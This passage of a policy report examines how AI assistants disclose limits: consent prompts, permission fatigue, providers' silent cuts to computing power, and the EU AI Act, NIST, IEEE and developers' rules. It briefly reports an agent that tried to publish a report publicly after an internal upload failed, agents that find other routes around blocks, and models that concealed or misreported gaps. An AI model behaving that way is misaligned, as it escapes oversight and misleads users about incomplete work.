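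Sometimes the law forbids disclosing the reason for a refusal as well as the data. Many countries, for example, prohibit banks from telling a customer that they have reported a payment as suspicious. If a bank's assistant explains all other delays but is vague about this one, the customer can guess why. The assistant could avoid this by never explaining delayed payments, but it should not invent a technical fault.

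### When the message becomes pressure

The message "I could do this better with access to your mail" may be true and useful. It may also be a way for the company that wrote it to collect more data, and the company often benefits if the user agrees.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets conditions for consent, and the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, leaves them in place. People must give consent freely, for a specific purpose, with enough information, and by a clear action. They must be able to withdraw it at any time, as easily as they gave it. Consent is not free if a person has no real choice or can't refuse without suffering for it. Regulators also look closely at whether a company makes a service depend on consent to data uses the service does not need.

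A trip planner can fairly safely say that it needs the user's calendar to check for clashes, because a user who refuses loses only the function that needs the data. Refusing to book a train until the user shares their contacts is riskier, because the booking doesn't require them. An imbalance of power can also make consent doubtful, so an employee's "yes" to an employer's assistant may count for little. The user's consent also doesn't cover the other people whose letters are in their mailbox.

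Consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data, and pressing "Allow" on a phone does not by itself satisfy the GDPR. But its conditions for consent are a good test for a message even where another ground applies.

The EU's privacy regulators work together in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2022 on Deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023) describe designs that push people into decisions about their data against their own interests. One is continuous prompting, which is asking repeatedly until the user gives in. Another is emotional steering, which is wording that makes people feel guilty or anxious about refusing, or unduly good about agreeing. The guidelines concern social media, but they rest on general duties. Arthur Cox's *The EDPB Sheds Light on the Use of Dark Patterns* lists these as respecting people's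 expectations, autonomy and choice, and being truthful about how a company uses data.

By these standards, the message "Connect your mail, calendar and contacts for the best results!" under every answer is a poor disclosure. It asks for more data than the task needs, doesn't say what is wrong with the answer, and reappears after every refusal. The trip planner's message in the table identifies a specific weakness, asks for one month of one calendar, and lets the user type in the dates instead. If the user declines, later plans can still include the note "I have not checked your calendar" without repeating the request.

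### Do reasons and timing change the answer?

Experiments on phone apps show how people respond to such requests. *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior* (Tan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) tested iPhone permission requests with and without the developer's reason. The approval rates in the table come from Xu's lecture slides, *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*, which summarise the experiment. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) had people use mock-ups of 30 Android apps. Each person saw four requests, either when the app opened or when it needed the data, and either with or without a reason. *Approximate vs Precise*, by Berke and Johnson of Google (2026), tested location requests from three kinds of app.

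| Experiment | Participants | Request | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 568 | Without a reason | 66% |
| | | With a reason | 74% |
| Elbitar and colleagues | 473 | When the app opened, without a reason | 74% |
| | | When the app needed the data, with a reason | 92% |
| Berke and Johnson | 2,579 | Wallpaper app | 57.1% |
| | | Local news app | 83.1% |
| | | Ride-sharing app | 97.6% |

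Elbitar and colleagues found that giving a reason for a request increased approval more than asking at the moment of need. A reason multiplied the odds of approval (approvals divided by refusals) by 2.73, while asking at the moment of need multiplied them by 1.48. From a starting approval rate of 74 percent, those ratios imply about 89 percent with a reason alone and 81 percent with better timing alone.

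Reasons also made people feel better informed, especially when the request came as the app opened and they had little other information. Neither reasons nor timing significantly changed how in control people felt. After allowing for other factors, people who granted access felt better informed than those who refused, but less satisfied with their decision and less in control of it. A company that tracks only how many people agree would miss these differences.

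People probably didn't weigh the content of the reasons. Tan and colleagues tested 14 reasons for a fictional party-planning app and found no significant difference in approval between them. When Elbitar and colleagues asked participants to recall the reasons, only 49 percent of the answers were correct. Any plausible reason may therefore raise approval, so giving one can benefit a company whether or not it helps the user.

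Berke and Johnson detected no such effect on people's choices when they compared giving no reason with giving a helpful one, an empty one ("Your location is needed for app functionality") or one that mentioned advertising. Only 32 percent of participants could identify the last reason they had seen. The result was the same among those who could, but that check covered only the ride-sharing app and 829 people. If they refused as rarely as everyone else, only about 20 of them refused, too few to show much. It is unclear why the overall result differs from the older ones. Berke and Johnson tested only requests for location, and people may have become more used to permission requests since 2014.

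The type of app did matter, and so did the choice between exact and approximate location. Of those who allowed access, 90.7 percent gave the ride-sharing app their exact location, while 71.3 percent gave the news app only an approximate one. People seem to choose sensibly between levels of access when the screen offers them side by side, although more than half of the participants also shared their location with a wallpaper app that had no need for it. An assistant could offer a similar choice for a calendar, letting the user share only when they are busy and not what the appointments are.

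All three experiments used screenshots or mock-ups, so nobody gave up any real data.

### When agents keep asking

A phone app may ask for access to the calendar once, but an agent can ask for permission every few minutes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier company figure of 93 percent.

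Such rates don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people tire. But the testers were not working on their own projects and may have tired sooner than people with something to lose. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

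Users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans and 3 percent of its single permission requests. This gap is some reason for an agent to ask at the start about all the data a job needs, although plans may simply give people more to disagree with. Asking at the start also suits an agent that will work through the night.

Some people approve an agent's requests out of habit, but private data could be an exception. Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, and 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent approved requests by default. But 61.7 percent said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 58.9 percent would never give it email or other personal information.

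People may be less strict in practice. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading private messages and recent bank transactions. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, one of which was access to private information.

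| | Asked every time | Asked because of their own "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approved reading private messages | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 17 of 23 (73.9%) |
| Approved reading bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |

The right-hand column exaggerates the difference because it leaves out the ten people who had chosen "never" for private information. When they and the two people who had chosen "allow" are included, the assistant read the messages of 19 out of 35 people (54 percent) and the bank transactions of 17 (49 percent). Both figures are still above 35 percent, though with groups this small the gap for any single action is uncertain. Across all seven unrequested actions, the share blocked was about 20 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group that decided everything case by case.

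Fatigue can't easily explain this result, because people with rules saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18. Perhaps choosing "ask" made them feel they had already taken precautions. Whatever the cause, a system should not treat an approved request as proof that the task needed the data.

One approval is also weak evidence that a person would approve the next request. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) analysed what 203 people in the US would let a future assistant share with various apps. According to the summary in *PrivacySIM* (2026), the same person might share their location with one app and withhold it from another, and few requests got the same answer from everyone. A machine should not treat permission to read a calendar for a trip as permission to read it for anything else.

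Many permission prompts give people too little information to make a decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that display "Allow this action?" with no context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effects clear. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything in advance.

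Automatic checks reduce the number of approval prompts, but they can deprive an agent of something it needs without the user knowing. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this, and the user was asked what to do. Often, though, a blocked agent finds another way without asking. If that way leaves out some of the data, the agent should say so in its result, even though nobody had to approve anything.

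None of these experiments measured trust after an assistant reported that privacy settings had limited its answer. Yan asked participants how much control they felt, and the ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, even though one group let through more unrequested actions. Elbitar and colleagues asked about control, satisfaction and feeling informed. Users might trust an assistant more for respecting a limit, or they might take the limit as an excuse for a poor answer. Results on permission requests can't show which reaction to expect.

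## Who tells the user when the provider cuts the computing power?

When an assistant isn't allowed to read a calendar, it gets an error message that it can pass on to the user. When the provider reduces the computing power behind the assistant's answers, there may be no error message, and the answer arrives as usual but may be slightly worse.

Providers have ordinary reasons to economise on computing power. Processors are expensive and scarce, and many people prefer a quick answer to a slightly better one. Providers can save in four main ways, though what reaches the model depends on how they have built the product.

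| Method | What the provider does | What the model typically receives |
|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort | Has the model do less computation before it answers | The same question, often with no mention of the setting |
| A smaller substitute model | Sends the question to a cheaper model | The conversation so far, with no sign that a larger model wrote the earlier replies |
| Shortened memory | Removes older parts of the conversation or of the model's reasoning | Whatever remains, often with no mark where text is missing |
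| A usage cap | Limits how much work a customer can request in a day or week | Nothing, because the account system keeps the count |

Agents already have trouble judging their own time and budget, and they have even less evidence about whether the provider has cut their computing power. A model can't compare its answer with the one it would have given at higher effort. A substitute model may identify itself correctly but have no information that the user selected a different one. If a user asks a model whether it is running at full power, its reply is probably a guess.

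The app or program around the model should therefore tell the user when computing power is cut. The provider sets the effort, chooses the model and keeps the account, so its software can display these details beside the answer without relying on the model to mention them.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for about six weeks in spring 2026 that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

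| Change | Dates | Purpose | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort by default instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, because long thinking made some users' screens appear frozen | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster return to sessions idle for more than an hour | A fault repeated the removal at every turn |
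| An instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default as a deliberate tradeoff. In its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results on most tasks but was much faster, and it made customers' usage allowances last longer. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff.

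The second change accidentally shortened the agent's memory. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after a long break. Instead, the software deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The fault also stopped the software from reusing stored text to make repeated requests cheaper. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that allowances were running out too fast, so customers could easily have mistaken the fault for a cut in their limits.

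Of the three changes, only the instruction to be brief clearly reached the model as text. It limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Claude could have told a user about the word limit, but it had no evidence that the limit was making its code worse. Anthropic didn't know this either, because several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. The drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests.

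A provider can't disclose a loss that it hasn't detected. At first, Anthropic struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and it needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the memory fault. It has since promised to have more staff use the same version as customers, to test every change to the standing instructions more broadly, and to release risky changes gradually.

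### Silent or announced?

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Quietly Reduced Thinking Power Without User Notice* described a change made without public announcement or warning. It quoted a 12 April post on X that accused Anthropic of lowering the default "without telling users". Anthropic had restored the default five days earlier. According to Fortune's coverage, as summarised in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, some users felt "gaslit" by the company's first response, which implied that nothing was wrong.

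Anthropic says a dialog in the product explained the lower default when it took effect. It also says "we never intentionally degrade our models."

The two sides directly contradict each other only about the default. Anthropic describes no notice for the other two changes, and it could not have announced a fault it didn't know about. Someone who had read the dialog in early March would still not have known why an agent was forgetful at the end of the month. A dialog is also easy to miss, and nobody sees it when an agent runs automatically overnight. One commenter quoted by InfoQ asked only that Anthropic tell users whenever it changes the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives).

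The claim about never degrading models is defensible if "models" means the trained models, which did not change. But Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly less intelligent answers in return for speed, and customers experience the whole product. The independent developer Willison (2026) likewise concluded that the models were not to blame but that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post named after Anthropic's.

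Some users suspected that Anthropic's real motive was to save money. The company gave waiting time as its reason, though it also told Fortune that computing power was a constraint across the industry. Both motives may have played a part, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

Users' measurements are harder to assess. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first and was reasoning less. InfoQ considers her findings consistent with the causes Anthropic identified but notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of them. Other users reported that Claude Code often passed parts of a job to Haiku, a cheaper model, which was visible only in detailed logs. This is unconfirmed, and Anthropic did not address it in its account.

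### Most users kept the lower setting

After the first complaints, Anthropic made the effort setting more visible by adding notices at startup and a selector in the interface. It also brought back "ultrathink", a keyword users can type to request deeper reasoning. Most users still kept the medium default.

This is the closest the episode comes to evidence about the effect of disclosure, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic gives no figure for "most" and there was no comparison group without notices. Many users may have been satisfied with medium effort, since someone correcting a spelling mistake gains little from a longer wait. Others may have dismissed the notices without reading them, as people seem to do with permission requests. Some may have read them but not connected a bad edit with a setting they had seen days earlier.

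Customers who gave Anthropic feedback said they would rather have higher intelligence by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks. But people who write to a company are seldom typical of its customers, so this doesn't show what the rest wanted.

The default probably affects what people get far more than a notice about it does. If so, a provider can't make a poor default acceptable by announcing it. A notice might do more if it appeared beside a result that the setting could have affected. For example, it could read, "I made this change at medium effort, and two tests still fail. Should I try again at high effort? It will take longer and use more of your allowance."

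### When a smaller model takes over

ChatGPT has responded in different ways when users reached a usage limit. For o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI said that a pop-up appeared and the user could no longer select the model, and that the top of each response showed which model had produced it.

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began switching users who reached their limit to a smaller model. According to the GPT-5 system card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, "a mini version of each model handles remaining queries" after the limit. In March 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

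OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from later in 2026, lists a limit of 160 messages every three hours for Plus and Go subscribers, after which ChatGPT switches to the mini version. Free users can't work out in advance when they will reach their limits, because these can vary with system conditions.

The same page describes three other settings that affect how much computation or memory an answer gets:

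- **Automatic switching.** The fast Instant model can pass a hard question to the slower Thinking model. This adds computation, and users can turn it off, but ChatGPT may not show that it has switched if the reasoning is brief.
- **Thinking time.** "Standard" replaced the longer "Extended" as the default for Plus subscribers, a change much like Anthropic's. Users can change it back with a control beside the message box on the website.
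- **Memory.** Instant can work with 16,000 tokens on the free plan, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro. A contract of 25,000 tokens would therefore fit on Plus but not on the free plan.

A hard stop is annoying but obvious. Switching to a smaller model lets the conversation continue, which is probably better for someone who wants a recipe and worse for someone halfway through a tax calculation. Neither of them can learn from a help page explaining the rule that the switch has just happened. The product could show a message such as, "You have reached your limit, so a smaller model will answer until 3:40. You can wait if you need the larger one." It should also label each answer with the model that wrote it.

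In September 2026, OpenAI stopped switching Plus and Pro subscribers to a mini model when they reached a limit in ChatGPT Voice, according to its release notes, *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések*. OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise and Team plan* describes a banner that business customers see when their included usage runs out.

A label helps only if it is correct. In August 2026, users on OpenAI's community forum claimed in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* that GPT-5.5 mini was answering them while the label showed GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has confirmed this. Someone replying in the name of OpenAI's team said that account activity could temporarily limit access to some models, even for paying customers, but gave no explanation for the label and said they could not give details of the checks. One user proposed running the same benchmark through a subscription and through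 the pay-per-use service, but different results could also come from other settings, so they wouldn't prove that OpenAI had swapped the model.

### Usage limits in late 2026

In November 2026, subscribers to Grok Bot, xAI's agent for longer tasks, complained that they were reaching their weekly limits days early. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied to one of them on X that the cost of serving the agent "was unsustainably high relative to revenue". IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Grok Bot Costs Are Unsustainably High* reports that this reply was the main explanation users received, and that it included no figures or information about future limits.

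Grok's official account attributed the change to adjusted allocations. It also said that a separate fault, since fixed, had made the usage display read too high but had not affected the actual count. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* reports that some users claimed their usage had jumped from 35 to 78 percent or from 50 to 100 percent while they were not using the agent. These readings are unconfirmed, and the display fault could explain some of them. Because the fault and the unannounced cut occurred in the same period, subscribers could not tell which was affecting their usage figures.

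OpenAI gave more notice, though not always in time. Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reported in August that the company was restoring five-hour limits for Plus subscribers on ChatGPT Work and on Codex, its programming agent, to manage its computing resources. In the autumn, it emailed subscribers about a plan to combine the allowances for ordinary chats and longer Work tasks. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* says a spokesperson expected a small number of heavy users to run out sooner, and that chats with the Instant model would stay unlimited. OpenAI had already reversed a planned cut for its $200 subscribers in October, after they objected. Early notice can therefore give customers a chance to change a decision, which a later explanation rarely does.

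On 26 November, OpenAI announced that it had been deducting too little from most users' allowances for its new GPT-6.2 models. After the correction, subscribers would reach their limits 40 percent faster with the Astra model and 25 percent faster with Sol, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*. If "40 percent faster" means the same work uses 1.4 times as much of the allowance, a subscriber can do about 29 percent less work with Astra than in the first week and, by the same calculation, 20 percent less with Sol. OpenAI did not charge subscribers for the earlier difference and gave them a one-off reset, but they had spent a week judging what their plan could do by the wrong rate.

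Google clearly announced that it was removing models from its programming tool Antigravity, but was vague about the new usage limits. For a week, the tool displayed notices that Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash would disappear (TecnoAndroid, *Antigravity, Google rimuove Gemini 4 Argon e azzera le quote*). Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, said the aim was to simplify the menu and concentrate computing power on the more popular Neon model (IT之家, *谷歌 Antigravity 为所有用户重置 Gemini 额度，允许从其他智能体框架调用 AGY*). He also reset everyone's usage limits on 1 December, but the announcement did not give the size of the new allowance (EconoTimes, *Antigravity Quotas Reset as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon Exit*, 2026).

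A subscriber to Google's most expensive plan then calculated that the weekly allowance had fallen 41 percent, from about 2,200 units to 1,300. TechRadar published this figure in *‘It is unacceptable’* while still waiting for Google to reply to its request for clarification, and the figure remains unconfirmed. An introductory discount on some models had ended the day before. If the discount was around 41 percent, its end alone could produce the same drop. However, some users said that their allowance for Hydrogen, a cheaper model, was also running out faster, which counts against that explanation.

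Usage meters that show only percentages hide this kind of change. If the subscriber's figures are right, a job of 220 units went from using 10 percent of the weekly allowance to using 17 percent, but the meter still showed "100 percent remaining" after a reset. Grok Bot subscribers asked for a display of how much each task consumes, which would have revealed the difference. Antigravity's usage panel now highlights any allowance that has fallen to 20 percent or less and, on some plans, offers an upgrade at that point.

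The meter should also show what it counts. Some Google subscribers complained that the company's internal safety checks were using up their allowance. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* says that automatic safety reviews in Work and Codex are free for people signed in with a ChatGPT account.

### Complaints without measurements

The only evidence of how these cuts affected trust comes from complaints and anecdotes. McNeal (2026), in *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits*, quotes someone who had cancelled two $200 accounts at OpenAI and bought one from Google a day before learning of the apparent cut there. Such stories show that some people were angry enough to leave, but not how many left or whether better notice would have kept them. Anthropic's remark about the medium default concerns behaviour, but no figures support it.

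The experiments on confidence displays are weak evidence for this case, because there the machine displayed its own uncertainty, while here a company chose the limit and saved money by it. A customer might trust the model as much as before but stop trusting the company, and answers to a questionnaire about "the AI" could easily mix up the two kinds of trust.

Secrecy may also leave customers suspicious after the cut has ended. One ChatGPT subscriber quoted by TechRadar believed that usage limits were deliberately confusing so that companies could offer less each month without anyone noticing. The quality of a language model's answers varies even when nothing has changed, so a customer who suspects this will keep finding apparent evidence for it.

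## What do laws, standards and developers' own rules require?

The companies in those disputes mostly decided for themselves how much to tell customers about cuts in computing power. Laws and standards limit that freedom for some kinds of system. Most of these rules call for a document that comes with the system, and few call for a message when the system lacks something it needs.

### The EU AI Act

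The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, and AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that reconciles a small firm's invoices would normally fall outside both groups. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

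Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must state the accuracy the deployer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They must also list the computing and hardware resources the system needs and, "when appropriate", specifications for the input data. The article does not specifically mention how long a task takes or which records the system needs permission to open, though either could count as a circumstance that affects accuracy.

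Article 14 covers the people who supervise the system while it runs. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable them to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

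The article does not specify a warning message or a deadline for one. A provider could argue that staff training and a status panel are enough. But an overseer would struggle to notice that last week's blood tests are missing if nothing on the screen shows it, so a regulator could reasonably read the article as requiring some signal. No court has decided between these readings because the duties have not taken effect.

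The legislators were more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. The legislators did not prescribe a message about missing data in similar detail.

After the 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, Article 13 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products listed in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. Article 14 is in the same section of the Act and follows the same timetable.

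### Telling the buyer and telling the operator

Recital 72 in the Act's explanatory preamble calls for transparency before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 72*). This helps buyers more than it helps operators in the middle of a task.

Suppose a hospital is considering software that reads X-rays, and the instructions state that accuracy falls from 94 to 81 percent on images less than 1,000 pixels wide. The head of radiology can use those figures to check the hospital's scanners or to choose another product. But a doctor on the night shift needs to know that the software's reading is less reliable than usual because the image on her screen is 700 pixels wide. The provider could not have included this in the instructions, which it wrote before the image existed.

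However, the instructions contain the information the software needs to produce the message. A developer can turn the 1,000-pixel limit into an automatic check on every image, and do the same with many other conditions in the instructions, but Article 13 doesn't require this. Without such a check, the doctor must remember the limit and measure the image herself, which few people would do during a night shift.

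Notice before purchase and notice during a task can't replace each other, but advance notice is better for some shortages. An operator who learns during a job that the software needs a faster processor usually can't buy one in time, and an employee can't renegotiate the company's access to patient records. A buyer who learns of these limits before signing a contract can deal with both.

### The NIST principle of knowledge limits

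The US standards institute NIST has proposed a principle that comes closer to telling people about a limit when it affects them. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) includes a "knowledge limits" principle, under which a system should identify cases that it was not designed or approved to handle and cases where its answers are unreliable.

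One report gives the example of software that identifies birds. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the software should reply that it can't find a bird. If the picture shows a blurred bird, it should reply that it found one but that "the image quality is too low to identify it". The second reply is a good disclosure of missing data because the user can easily work out that a sharper photograph would help. Another example in the same report, "system processes slowed because of overheating", names a hardware fault and its effect on processing time.

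The report states the principle in two ways that could lead to different results. In its summary, a system "only operates" under the conditions it was designed for and with sufficient confidence. In the fuller version, a system should identify and declare its limits. Read strictly, the summary might require the agent with nine months of invoices to refuse the whole reconciliation. Under the fuller version, the agent could reconcile the nine months and declare the gap, which is more useful to the firm's owner.

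Phillips and colleagues also note that written and spoken explanations depend on someone paying attention, while a siren or flashing light can alert someone who isn't. Better wording on the receiver's screen would not have been enough on the Royal Majesty.

The report suggests that declaring limits can increase trust by preventing misleading, dangerous or unjust outputs. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and the experiments on confidence displays support it only weakly. The principles are non-binding proposals, and Phillips and colleagues address them only to systems that are intended or required to be explainable.

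### IEEE 7001

IEEE, an international association of engineers, has published a voluntary standard called IEEE 7001-2021. It covers robots as well as software, and it sets out five levels of transparency for each of several groups, including users, accident investigators and the general public, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft and give a shortened version of the levels for users of robots:

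| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot will behave in different circumstances |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" |
| 5 | Not defined |

Levels 3 and 4 come closest to a message during use, but they work only when the user asks. A user whose robot comes back with half the parts will probably ask why and learn that the battery was low, but someone who gets a plausible sales total calculated from half a table has no reason to ask. Level 4 could also help before the job. The owner of the small firm could ask, "What would you do if you couldn't find an invoice?" and learn whether the agent would guess.

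To comply with the draft, a system only has to reach level 1 for a single group, so a robot qualifies if it has a suitable manual or just records what happens around it for accident investigators. Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and want companies to state the level reached for each group. They expect designers to choose the levels by assessing the risk. In their example, a fictional hospital cleaning robot needs only levels 1 and 2 for its users because it has few behaviours, which it signals with lights and sounds.

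In its statement of purpose, IEEE presents transparency as a way of "adjusting expectations and, hence, building confidence". Those two aims can conflict, because a user who learns that a robot can't see in dim light may rightly have less confidence in it at night. Winfield and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations can make people too confident in a system, and list this as one of the draft's unsolved problems.

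### Rules that developers write for their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. These are the only texts discussed here that were written specifically for language models, and they address unfinished work more directly than the others.

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model given an instruction beyond its capabilities should say explicitly that it can't follow it, then try to follow the rest, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. With the invoices, the model would point out the three missing months and match the other nine. The rule has an exception for confidential information, so the model may sometimes have to be vague, as with the question about Sam's health file. The document also lists expressing uncertainty as a way to reduce the harm from mistakes.

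OpenAI added principles for agents in September 2025. Under these, an agent should act only within limits, including costs, that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and should minimise and disclose irreversible actions. An agent that expects to exceed its budget would therefore have to ask before continuing. In August 2026, the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

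Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, states that Claude should be open about deciding not to help with all or part of a task. It should not quietly hand over a worse result, which the constitution treats as a form of dishonesty. Claude need not always give its reasons. It should also be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. This second rule matters more for resource limits, because an agent that lacks files it needs hasn't chosen to hold anything back.

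Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and in the tests where agents' tools failed, models from both companies sometimes concealed or misreported gaps.

A model also can't tell users about limits it has no evidence of. The Model Spec explains that ChatGPT cuts the history of very long conversations, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see. That passage doesn't require anyone to tell them. The same problem arises when the provider makes changes. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 at two settings because users preferred faster answers, and accidentally reduced it at the Extended setting as well. It restored the Extended setting 25 days later.

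In the same document, OpenAI itself promises further transparency when it adapts model behaviour "in significant ways" in products such as ChatGPT, for example through standing instructions to the model. It is unclear whether a shorter thinking time counts.

### How the texts compare

| Text | Shortages covered | Document or message | When | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Data and hardware by name, others if they affect accuracy | Document | Supplied with the system | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
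| AI Act, Article 14 | None by name, but overseers must be able to notice anomalies | Tools for oversight, no specific message | During use, no deadline | Providers, with some measures left to deployers, from December 2027 |
| NIST knowledge limits | Any that makes an answer unreliable | Message | In place of the unreliable answer | Nobody |
| IEEE 7001, draft levels for users | None by name | Manual, or answers on request | No deadline | Companies that claim those levels |
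| OpenAI's Model Spec | Any that stops the model following an instruction | Message | In the response, no deadline | OpenAI's models, by the company's own choice |
| Anthropic's constitution | Any that leaves work undone | Message | No deadline | Claude, by the company's own choice |

None of the six gives a time in seconds or minutes, as UN Regulation No. 157 does for cars. Permission also gets little attention. The GDPR sets conditions for asking for consent, but those conditions don't cover how an assistant should report that a refusal has left its answer incomplete.

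### Should messages during use be compulsory?

The UN regulation is the clearest precedent for legally requiring machines to tell people about their limits. It sets the timing of takeover requests rather than leaving it to manufacturers, because a driver can't prepare for a failure that only the car has detected. The same argument applies when an AI agent gives a user a total without indicating that rows are missing. A company may also have a reason not to disclose a limit, since admitting that a smaller model wrote an answer could lose it a customer. Phillips and colleagues support such messages as good design but don't call for a law requiring them.

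Google (2020) set out much of the opposing case in its comments on the draft of the NIST report. It objected that the draft seemed to want every system to explain every output, although someone who dislikes a film recommendation can scroll past it. The company argued that duties should grow with the risk, and that a general document such as a model card, which describes a model's design, uses and limitations, can sometimes inform people better than an explanation of each result. It added that explanations can reduce accuracy, expose private data or help people game a system.

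The final NIST report recognises that some AI systems may not need explanations, and its first principle no longer includes the phrase "all outputs", which Google had quoted from the draft. Other organisations could also comment, so Google's letter may not have caused the change.

Google's objections concern explanations in general and apply less well to explanations of resource limits. One of its examples was GPT-3, a language model whose 175 billion parameters nobody could follow in an explanation. Software can report that the October file is missing without explaining those parameters, and doing so takes little extra work if it has already recorded the failed search. The privacy objection is stronger, because even a truthful refusal can reveal that a file exists.

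A better argument against a broad rule is that it would lead to needless warnings. A company that risks a fine for silence but not for a false alarm will warn too often, and users may stop responding. Phillips and colleagues mention this "cry-wolf" effect in weather alerts and suggest that a little more information might help. A legal duty could instead lead companies to put another generic disclaimer under every answer.

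Settings also vary too much for one detailed rule. Winfield and colleagues found it hard to write definitions general enough for all autonomous systems and still precise enough to test. An inspector can check in a minute whether a robot has a manual, but checking its messages about missing resources takes much longer because the inspector has to withhold those resources.

A message's usefulness also depends on who receives it. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter of the ZEW economic research institute criticises people who regard human oversight as a "panacea". He points out that people don't always judge a machine's decisions well, partly because they can't always see how it reached them. Compulsory messages would give overseers better information, but a tired hospital doctor checking 300 readings a night alone would still struggle to judge them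 well.

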